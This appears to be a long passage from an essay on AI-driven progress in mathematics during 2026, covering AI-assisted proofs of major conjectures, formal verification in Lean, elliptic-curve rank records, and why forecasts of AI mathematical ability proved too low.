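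These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Real models can also read only a limited amount of text at once, while the theorems for unlimited steps assume no such limit. An agent can overcome much of this limit by saving its notes in files and writing programs to do long calculations, and it is then limited mainly by the computer it runs on.

The theorems also matter for how to divide a computing budget. *Let Me Think!* argues that on some problems, one long chain of reasoning can accomplish as much as exponentially many short ones. On those problems, a company that splits its budget among thousands of short attempts could miss a proof that one long attempt would find.

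## Which kinds of mathematics might resist current methods?

Logic limits what people can prove as much as what machines can prove, so it can't be used to predict where AI will struggle first. Sceptics have suggested more practical obstacles. Models may only be able to recombine existing techniques. They may be poor at building theories, or at fields where people argue through pictures and Lean's libraries cover little. They may also produce proofs that nobody understands. The results of autumn 2026 weaken the arguments about new techniques and particular fields. The arguments about theories and understanding are harder to test, because no program can reliably score a good definition or a clear explanation.

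### Known techniques and new ideas

In March 2026, Terence Tao remarked that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect the solutions to require new mathematics. If models can only combine ideas from their training data, they might solve every problem that existing techniques can solve and then make no further progress.

A machine that knew only the techniques of 1949 would very likely have failed to prove the Weil conjectures, however many copies people ran. André Weil made these conjectures that year about how many solutions polynomial equations have when you keep only the remainders after dividing by a prime. Stepanov's method covers the simplest case, with two unknowns. For any number of unknowns, Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues spent years building a theory called étale cohomology, which treats the solutions somewhat like a geometric shape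 with holes. Pierre Deligne used it to prove the last and hardest conjecture in 1974, and every known proof of that conjecture uses a theory of this kind.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis looked like another problem that would need a new theory. It is the claim that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Before October 2026, mathematicians could only rule out zeros in a region beside that line that narrows as you go up. They couldn't show that the error in the formula for counting primes stays below any fixed power of x less than 1, even x^0.999. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This bound allows much larger errors than the full hypothesis does, but many applications only need some fixed power below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's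 consequences already follow from the weaker one.

Number theorists then analyzed the proof in detail. They found unexpected connections between old concepts but no new concepts, though they had long expected that a proof would need them. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Some of those ideas came from Dunn and Radziwiłł, who had developed the tools for a different problem. Dunn didn't expect to see them here, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. That problem goes back to Ernst Kummer in the 1840s. For primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, he added up cos(2πn³/p) for every n from 0 to p − 1. The total always lies between −2√p and 2√p. For p = 7 it is about 4.74, close to the upper limit of 5.29. Kummer found that about half of his totals were between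 √p and 2√p, the top quarter of the range. This bias fades as the primes get larger, and Dunn and Radziwiłł worked out how quickly, but they had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

The sceptics were therefore right about how the model worked, but they wrongly predicted which problem it would fail to solve. Nobody can tell in advance whether an open problem needs new concepts, because there may be an unnoticed proof that uses only old ones. The number of combinations is also enormous, since there are about 166 million ways to choose three techniques from 1,000 known ones, before deciding how to apply them.

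People also rely heavily on recombination. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. His own favourite technique turned up in two unrelated October proofs. He concludes that mathematicians shouldn't fall back on whatever qualities they currently consider human, because their role would then keep shrinking.

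There is also some evidence of new ideas. In August, after Claude produced its paper on the zeros of the zeta function, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. The full Riemann proof is harder to classify. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* lists mostly established tools, such as theta lifts and Galois representations. But Alpöge says the ideas that first suggested chaining the lifts together were simple and new. Those ideas came from his joint work with Claude, so they aren't clear evidence of what a model can invent by itself.

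AI has also made sudden progress where people had been advancing slowly. Multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the usual method. Between 1990 and 2024, people lowered the best known exponent from about 2.376 to 2.371. Vitalik Buterin's *What AI math is like* (2026) lists an AI method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, along with a way to multiply large whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps. Most of these methods are "galactic", meaning they are faster only for inputs too large to matter. Even if they weren't, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would reduce the number of steps by a factor of only about five for n = 1,000,000. Small adjustments to the old methods had achieved little for decades, so the AI method may rest on a new idea, though a large improvement doesn't prove that.

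Sceptics could still say that AI had solved the famous problems that happened to be easier than they looked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replies in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other problem, as the test of AI's progress. This is a good answer to the charge that the test was chosen afterwards, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because Alpöge contributed so much.

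On balance, recombining known ideas has proved far more powerful than sceptics expected, and models have probably produced some new ideas too. But no AI result so far has introduced anything comparable to étale cohomology.

### Building theories

In his essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" (2000), the mathematician Timothy Gowers distinguished mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, such as Erdős, from those who mainly want to build and understand theories, such as Grothendieck. Gowers thought most mathematicians did some of both, and he defended the problem-solvers, whose fields he thought got too little respect.

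AI training strongly favours solving problems because a grader can compare a proof with a fixed statement, whereas a definition has no statement to match. Lean will accept a pointless definition as readily as a profound one. Tests face the same difficulty. Bellard (2026), writing about First Proof, quotes an explanation that such tests use small, well-defined questions because, if you asked a model for a big question or a framework, it "would be much harder to evaluate its performance".

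People have tried to automate this work before. In 1976 Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM, which started with about a hundred simple concepts and rules of thumb about what makes a concept interesting. It arrived at the prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but eventually stopped producing interesting results. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed inequalities about networks and discarded any that failed on its stored examples. Mathematicians wrote papers about some of the remaining inequalities. Both programs worked in areas where a computer could test a conjecture on many small cases, and Graffiti didn't have to invent definitions.

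The best-known AI results of 2026 nearly all settle statements that people had already made. Nicholas Williams pointed out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. It is hard to know how much this gap matters. OpenAI gave its model a list of problems to solve, so the October results are little evidence of whether it could have proposed good problems.

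A definition could be rewarded according to how much it shortens other proofs. Suppose a new definition and its basic properties take 200 lines of Lean, and they make each of 100 existing proofs 10 lines shorter. The library shrinks by 800 lines, and a program can confirm this without human judgment. The right concept can also turn an impossibly long proof into a page or two, as with Boolos's dominoes.

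But this measure would miss some of the best theories for a long time. Étale cohomology took thousands of pages to develop before it proved useful, so a program that counted lines would have penalized it for years. The measure would also favour short but obscure definitions. Avigad and colleagues, experienced formalizers, say that part of the pleasure of writing Lean by hand is realizing that you can make a concept more elegant or better suited to its purpose. They want libraries that help people generalize results and find connections between fields, and a line count only partly measures how well a library does this.

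Proof-writing agents routinely invent auxiliary definitions and lemmas, some of which may be useful elsewhere, so the line between solving problems and building theories isn't sharp. Current methods may struggle with theories that take years to develop before they help to prove anything, because nobody has found a way to reward such work quickly.

### Fields with few formal definitions, or many pictures

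Early AI successes came mostly from one kind of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says that the greatest of these successes had been answers to Erdős's problems, and that mathematicians were studying what makes those problems unusual. Many of them need few definitions. You can explain the unit distance problem to a child, and its Lean statement takes only a few lines. In algebraic geometry, by contrast, a student may need to spend a year learning definitions to understand a problem.

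The October release covered a much wider range of fields. Theoretical computer science and combinatorics together make up only about a fifth of its 372 results. These counts don't show which fields are easiest for the model, because OpenAI hasn't said how many problems it tried in each.

The clearest testimony comes from group theory. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the field's major open problems on OpenAI's list, but was relieved that the Whitehead conjecture was not among them. It says that if you can shrink every sphere drawn in a two-dimensional shape built from points, lines and discs to a point, you can do the same in any connected piece of that shape. The release included a refutation of the closely related Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture. Mladen Bestvina and Noel Brady had proved in 1997 that at least one of the two conjectures must be false, so the model's result is consistent with the Whitehead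 conjecture being true. One unsolved problem doesn't show that a whole type of mathematics is out of reach, and the next model may solve it.

The evidence is mixed on whether reliance on visual intuition makes topology and geometry harder for AI. Specialists in these fields often find an argument by imagining how a shape bends or folds, and their papers can leave much of this to the reader. In June, all four systems in First Proof failed on Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry. But the October list includes a proof of the Cannon conjecture, which is about recognizing the symmetries of a curved three-dimensional space from algebraic information alone. It also includes a refutation, in four dimensions, of the Borel conjecture that certain shapes are completely determined by the loops you can draw in them. Henry Wilton, who cares about the Cannon conjecture, hadn't yet looked at that proof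 in detail when he gave his reaction.

If these proofs are right, models don't seem to need pictures the way people do. A topologist may draw a picture to find a proof, but the published version has to put the argument into words and symbols, which models can learn from. Models may even do better in dimensions that nobody can picture. When a published proof does depend on a picture, models have less to learn from, but nobody has measured how much this matters.

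Poor coverage in Lean looks more like a temporary obstacle. In May 2026, Meta's formalization of 26 textbooks was still "riddled with errors", according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. By November, Anthropic could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, down from 11 days in September. By then Axiom had finished the two huge projects on finite groups and algebraic geometry, and had also formalized the Weil conjectures and seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras. In the finite groups project, Axiom also found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

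Computers also verified Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced the proof in 2013, and it ran to more than 500 pages after he fixed some problems. Formal methods can therefore handle long arguments in several very different fields. A field with no Lean definitions still starts at a disadvantage, and someone has to check any new definitions an AI writes, but each project reduces the number of such fields.

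### The Millennium problems that remain

Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, before AI could help. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled half of the Yang–Mills problem. In early December, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, were still open.

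P versus NP is unusual because people have proved that some familiar methods can't settle it. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer an oracle, a device that answers one particular type of question in a single step. They found one oracle that would make P equal to NP and another that would make them different. Many standard arguments about computers work whichever oracle you add, so they can't settle the question.

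In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier. A common way to show that a function is hard to compute is to find a property that it has and that no easy function has. They called such a proof natural if most functions have the property and a computer can quickly test for it. Such a test would also distinguish truly random functions from the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography. If strong pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that P and NP are different.

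These barriers make the need for new ideas precise here, since a proof has to avoid both. AI has come closer to a proof without overcoming them. The AI proof that VP ≠ VNP settles a version of the question that concerns polynomials, but ordinary programs can do things that this version doesn't allow. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't show that P = NP either. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but for n = 10,000 it would need about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 100 million for a method that takes n² steps.

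Some bettors are much more optimistic. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market put the chance of settling P versus NP before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, before the Riemann proof. He calls the rise an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Such a shape has holes and other features that topologists can detect, and the conjecture is a claim about which of these come from smaller shapes also defined by polynomial equations. OpenAI has withdrawn its October paper on one special case. The problem combines several of the difficulties above, since it requires a lot of theory and Lean lacks many of the definitions.

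Physicists have good evidence for the mass gap from computer simulations, so hardly anyone doubts that it exists. The existence proof gives mathematicians a definite object to study, but they still have to prove that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture connects an elliptic curve equation's solutions in fractions with its solutions in remainders. For example, the equation y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating steps like this gives every solution in fractions from the first one. The curve's rank is the smallest number of starting points needed, ignoring a finite set of special solutions, and is 1 for this curve.

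Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used an early computer to count solutions in remainders. Let N_p be the number of solutions for a prime p, plus one for an extra point at infinity. They conjectured that multiplying together N_p/p for every prime p up to x gives about

C × (log x)^r

where C is a constant and r is the rank. So a curve with many independent solutions in fractions should also have more solutions in remainders than usual. People have proved that the rank is as predicted when the prediction is 0 or 1. Their main tool is a recipe that constructs a solution in fractions, but for predicted ranks of 2 or more, the recipe produces nothing useful. This looks very much like a case where someone has to find a new method, although the same was true of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

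### The race for high-rank curves

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a more measurable example of AI building on a human technique. Almost all curves have rank 0 or 1, and curves of high rank are extremely hard to find.

| Rank | When | Who found the curve |
|---|---|---|
| at least 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| at least 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| at least 30 and at least 31 | August 2026 | Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
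| at least 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

In *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, Elkies (2026) explains the method behind the earlier records. He found a surface that contains a different elliptic curve for almost every fraction t, along with 17 formulas that each turn t into a solution on the corresponding curve. None of the formulas can be derived from the others, so a typical curve in the family has a rank of at least 17. Elkies then looked for values of t that gave extra solutions, and in 2006 he found that t = −9529/5471 brings the rank to at least 28. As far as he knows, every known curve with a rank above 24 came from this surface until the summer of 2026.

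Elkies hadn't published the surface's equation, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. He expected that others could work it out from his notes, but to his surprise nobody did until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein succeeded with help from Claude and Grok. The first curve of rank at least 30 appeared a day later. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a fairly simple prompt and an internal version of Claude. They already knew a great deal about elliptic curves.

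Alpöge and Howell hadn't revealed their method when Elkies wrote his paper, but he checked that neither of their curves belongs to his family, so they didn't simply search his surface. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* reported that the AI-assisted searches still used a technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Both accounts could be right if the searches applied his technique to a different surface.

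A team that includes Elkies holds the newest record. theHigherGeometer (2026) posted the curve's equation, whose two large coefficients have 71 and 106 digits. The curve's rank is known to be at least 32. According to *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (2026), it is exactly 32 if the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the generalized Riemann hypothesis are true.

AI therefore helped to raise the record by three in about two months, after people had needed 18 years to raise it by one. But mathematicians mainly want to know whether the rank has a limit. Quanta Magazine reports that most experts once expected curves of every rank, but that more recent evidence suggests there is a limit. Finding curves one at a time can't settle the question. That would take either a proof that covers every elliptic curve or a construction that produces curves of ever higher rank,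 and neither people nor AI have found one.

### Proofs that nobody can read

In 1994 the topologist William Thurston argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not just how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem, and that they wanted to understand why it was true, which the calculation didn't show.

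Thurston also gave an example from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, which are ways to divide a shape into layers. Within a few years, most people had left the field, partly because they thought he was solving everything and partly because his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. In his later work on three-dimensional shapes, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking, and that field grew. A company that publishes hundreds of results in a day could drive mathematicians away much more strongly than Thurston did.

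One person reading 20 pages a day would need about 34 years to finish the 250,000-page written Riemann proof. Alpöge says producing a "huge, unreadable document" with all the detail would be routine, and regards the proof as only one step towards understanding the argument.

The usual reply to Thurston is that people can simplify a proof later, and they often have. In the 1940s, Weil had to rebuild much of algebraic geometry to prove the two-variable case of his conjectures. Stepanov found a far more elementary approach in 1969, and Enrico Bombieri later reduced it to a few pages. Alpöge expected his own proof to become much simpler too, "likely immediately", and he was largely right.

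Rubinstein released a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later. On November 25, Luke Sernau, some of his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. A week later, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate about primes, but did not derive the hardest part of that estimate.

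| Date | Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 20 | original Lean proof | about 17 million lines | nothing |
| November 22 | Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | thirteen statements |
| November 25 | Sernau's compact edition | about 76,000 lines | nothing |
| November 25 | Sernau's readable edition | about 300,000 lines | nothing |
| December 2 | Holtz's derivation | short | the main arithmetic bound |

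The compact edition appeared five days after the original and has about 1/220 as many lines. Some of the reduction surely came from removing the bloat common in AI-written code. Still, the result shows that AI can help simplify proofs as well as find them. Lean makes this easier because a program can confirm that the shorter version still proves the same theorems. Developers could reward a model for each line it removes.

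They have no such reward for clarity. The edition meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof is not the easiest to follow. At 50 lines a page, the readable edition would fill 6,000 pages. People most want to understand why the arithmetic bound is true, and a short outline like Holtz's does not help much with that.

Mathematicians want an explanation. On December 1, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Some AI results have already provided explanations. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's unit distance result and Anthropic's August paper on the zeta function because they added to people's understanding and other mathematicians built on them.

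Understanding a proof can also lead to new ones. Alpöge started on the Riemann hypothesis because he read an argument in the October release and recognized Stepanov's method in it. If he hadn't been able to follow the argument, he might have missed the connection. A model can read far more than he can, and may eventually find such connections without any explanation written for people. Until models can do this reliably, unreadable proofs will slow the discovery of new ones, at least where people and machines work together.

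## Will proof-writing ability keep improving?

AI will probably keep getting better at writing proofs for at least another year. Lean can check as many attempts as anyone wants to make, costs are falling, and recent models have solved problems that earlier ones could not. The pace of improvement is much harder to predict. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, but the best models have already tried and failed to solve many of the remaining problems.

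### Early forecasts

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs, predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. They were far too optimistic, but in recent years most forecasters have been too pessimistic.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The typical respondent expected a machine to match the best Putnam contestants in about 34 years, and to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals in about 43. DeepSeek's 2025 model solved 11 of the 12 problems on a past Putnam paper, so the Putnam estimate was probably about 25 years too long. The journal estimate is harder to judge, because the question also required the machine to come up with the theorems. In 2026 people still supplied most of the statements to be proved.

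In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of 12,500 contest problems with short answers. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022, but a Google model called Minerva scored 50%. They hadn't expected that score until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even their forecast implied surprisingly fast progress.

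The next year, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament that included superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies achieved that score in July 2025.

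Forecasts over shorter periods have sometimes done better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast of FrontierMath scores for 2025 was basically right.

### Forecasts of the Millennium problems

Many people have also tried to predict when someone would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, especially the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has several questions on the subject. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) collect some of the later forecasts.

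| Date | Who | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Sep 2025 | experts (LEAP) | Will AI solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| Nov 2025 | users of Metaculus | When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | December 2059 | November 2026 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users (Mowshowitz) | When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | 2040s | November 2026 |
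| 2026 | superforecasters (Williams) | Will another Millennium problem fall by the end of the year? | 10% | Riemann, November 2026 |
| Oct 2026 | Terence Tao (Häggström) | When might AI help to prove the Riemann hypothesis? | 2050 | November 2026 |
| Nov 2026, days before the proof | Metaculus users (Häggström) | When will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis? | 2035 | November 2026 |

The November 2025 row comes from a question with only 21 forecasters. Bettors were a little more hopeful. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance at 29% before 2027 and 82% before 2040. In June, according to Coinrithm, Manifold traders gave AI about a 42% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis before 2035.

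AI was no better at forecasting its own progress. Mowshowitz describes a case in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When Claude later reviewed its mistakes, it identified the biggest as failing to consider why someone was asking, since people seldom ask about a 40-day window unless something has happened.

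One of the best forecasts came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, although he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved it 20 months after he spoke, about two months later than he had suggested.

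### Why most forecasts were too low

Some of the forecasts were low largely because of the rule LEAP's question uses. It counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says this rule led him to put the chance at only 2% by 2027, rising to 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof the day it came out, the Clay institute couldn't accept it before September 2028, so the experts' 10% by 2027 was probably too high under this rule.

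Traders sometimes overlooked this rule. In June 2026 the prices in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Under the two-year rule, that would require a solution published by the end of 2025, and nobody had published one that experts accepted. Other questions set conditions that the Riemann proof may take years to meet. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof at 75%, but that question counts a proof only if a prestigious journal publishes it.

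Many forecasters also relied on history. People had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution in any two years is about 8%, close to the experts' 10%. This is a sensible starting point if the people and tools working on a problem stay much the same, but AI was changing both.

Others judged by how hard the problems felt. One mathematician on the LEAP panel said that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about any of the Millennium problems. Epoch AI found that in the one 2025 forecast that was badly off, about a cybersecurity test, several people had similarly stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in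 its scores.

An AI's failures were also a poor guide to what the next version could do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says that Claude's August paper on the zeta function began when a staff member told Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The problem lasted only three more months, although a forecaster who read this could reasonably have expected it to last for years.

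The Metaculus dates make the error look worse than it was, because many users enter a prediction and never update it. Suppose 12 people predict 2050, and after surprising news only five change their answer to 2028. The median is still 2050. Metaculus gives newer predictions more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Mowshowitz thinks active forecasters expected a Riemann proof somewhat before 2035, but well after 2026.

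The effect is easier to see in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a forecasting question about when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a journal. In January 2025, the median among 14 forecasters was December 2033. By June 2026, the median among 17 forecasters was December 2035, even though AI had by then reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. People who followed this news are unlikely to have thought the date had moved back by two years.

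The forecasts in the table aren't independent tests either. A single burst of progress in 2026 made nearly all of them look bad at once, and an event with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. People also tend to quote the worst forecasts after a surprise. An older Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, on which 182 forecasters put the chance at 58%, gets much less attention. Still, the errors on long-range questions have been so large and so often in the same direction that a new forecast of slow progress needs a good reason.

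### The case for further gains

In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) explains that mathematics suits AI well because people agree on what counts as a correct proof, a computer can check one without any experiment, and a huge amount of mathematical writing is available digitally. These advantages remain when a model passes human level. One LEAP expert doubted that training could take models beyond experts, because somebody has to create problems with suitable rewards. With Lean, however, the reward doesn't depend on an expert's ability to judge the proof, and checkers have already accepted a Riemann proof that no person has read in full.

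Progress also makes training easier, because a model learns only from problems that it solves some of the time. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include a success it can learn from. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, about 57% will. A slightly better model can therefore learn from problems that were nearly useless for training its predecessor. New proofs also add training material. The October release alone added about 156 complete Lean proofs.

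Costs are falling too. A correct First Proof solution from OpenAI's public model cost about $23 in June and about $5 in October, though the problems were different.

Models will probably keep growing as well. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was increasing four- or fivefold each year. Developers haven't disclosed the size of the models behind the 2026 results, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from size and how much from better training. Williams says AI that is good at mathematics might also help design better AI. He thinks the Riemann proof could foreshadow even faster progress, but says nobody knows.

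The history of chess suggests that human level isn't a natural stopping point. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the rival Navier–Stokes proof, called September's events a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), he adds that mathematics is changing faster than ever. Chess programs kept improving long after 1997 and are now far stronger than any person. But a chess program can practise against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. A prover needs a supply of good problems at the right difficulty, and these are harder to generate than chess games.

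De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, discuss whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many have said of chess and Go. In one sense it can't, because there are infinitely many problems and no limit to how hard they get. But AI could still leave very few problems that people can solve and it can't.

### The case for a slowdown

AI has solved the problems closest to its abilities first, so the number of new results from a fixed list can fall even as its ability rises. Suppose again that 600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were neglected ones, and that the model solved half of them and 2% of the rest. It would have solved 368 problems, leaving 300 neglected ones and about 3,330 hard ones. If the next model solved half of the remaining neglected problems and 4% of the hard ones, its success rate on hard problems would be twice as high, but it would produce only about 283 new results.

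Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that saying the Riemann hypothesis was just easier than it looked is mostly a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepted that explanation but replied that much better AI methods might also be "easier than expected" to find. Other famous problems could be easier than they look too. But AI has already tried all the Millennium problems, at least briefly, and the ones it didn't solve are likely to be harder on average than the ones it did.

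Tao wrote in October that most problems at the frontier were still unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". This fairly corrects the impression that press releases give. It is weaker as a forecast, because it described the models available in October, and an Anthropic model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis the next month.

Harder problems may also need much longer proofs, which leave more room for mistakes. If each page has a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, a four-page proof is right 96% of the time, a 100-page proof 37% of the time, and a 1,000-page proof almost never. Before the results of autumn 2026, Nature reported that AI could write proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expected ten-page proofs soon and said hundred-page proofs were beyond the models at the time. OpenAI then produced a 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. Length has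 therefore been much less of an obstacle than it seemed, probably because a model can check each part of a proof before building on it.

Money could be a tighter limit. In Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), an amateur describes spending $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage to get one much smaller result. He guesses that the Riemann proof used at least 1,000 times as much computing, which would cost at least $1.3 million at the same prices. If a remaining problem needed 100 times as many tokens as Navier–Stokes, solving it would cost about $650 million, and few companies would pay that for a theorem.

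Whether cost stops progress depends on whether prices keep falling. If they kept falling as fast as the cost of a First Proof solution did between June and October, they would fall about 90-fold in a year, nearly offsetting a hundredfold increase in difficulty. That pace probably won't last, because part of the drop came from a single new model, but even a tenfold drop would cut the $650 million to $65 million.

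Companies might also choose to slow down. Häggström fears the Riemann proof mainly because of what it suggests about AI research. He thinks AI could be good enough within months to start improving itself, and there may be little time left to keep it under control. Andrew Sutherland, who later helped check the Riemann proof, said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. If worries like these led a company to delay training its next model by six months, its existing models could still work on open problems, so the delay would hold back new abilities more than it reduced the number of new proofs.

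Some mathematicians expect people to remain important even if AI's technical skill keeps rising. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a report in which Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences argues that people will still be essential for finding promising questions and supplying key ideas. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof supports this for 2026. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds mathematicians' public reactions generally positive, though he says their daily work will inevitably change.

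### What to expect by the end of 2027

If proof-writing ability keeps improving, a new model should solve a good share of the 3,600 or so problems left over from October, and far more than two of the 68 Erdős problems that Bloom selected, for the same $300 each. At least one more Millennium problem may also be solved. If progress is slowing down, new models will mostly find more results in areas where AI already does well. Solutions to the leftover problems will become rarer and more expensive, and famous problems will be solved mainly when an expert supplies the direction.

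Further gains look more likely than a slowdown over this period. The arguments for a slowdown are reasonable, but similar ones could have been made before each of the big results of 2026. There is much less evidence about the hardest problems, because a single solution could come from a lucky approach and a year without one wouldn't mean much.

Forecasts of when P versus NP will be solved show how unsure people are. In November 2025, Metaculus users expected a solution in September 2072. A year later, just after the Riemann proof, real-money betting odds implied a better than even chance of a solution before 2028. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction and thought the odds for other dates made little sense. He thought the implied 16% chance that someone would solve the problem and have the solution verified in the last 37 days of 2026 was too high, and that the odds for 2029, 2030 and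 2035 were too low.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If the chance of a solution is 16% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, then a problem still open at the start of 2027 has about a 40% chance of being solved that year. If these chances are spread evenly over the days they cover, a solution is about three times as likely on a given day in December 2026 as on a given day in 2027, even though AI should be better by then. If the chance stayed at 40% a year, the cumulative chance would reach about 70% by the end of 2028 and 82% by the end of 2029.

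The December price would make sense if traders had heard that a solution was on its way. The writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out the jump, said he wasn't betting, partly because he doubted that his rumours were better than those of the people betting. But rumours about mathematics can be badly wrong, like the one that set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.
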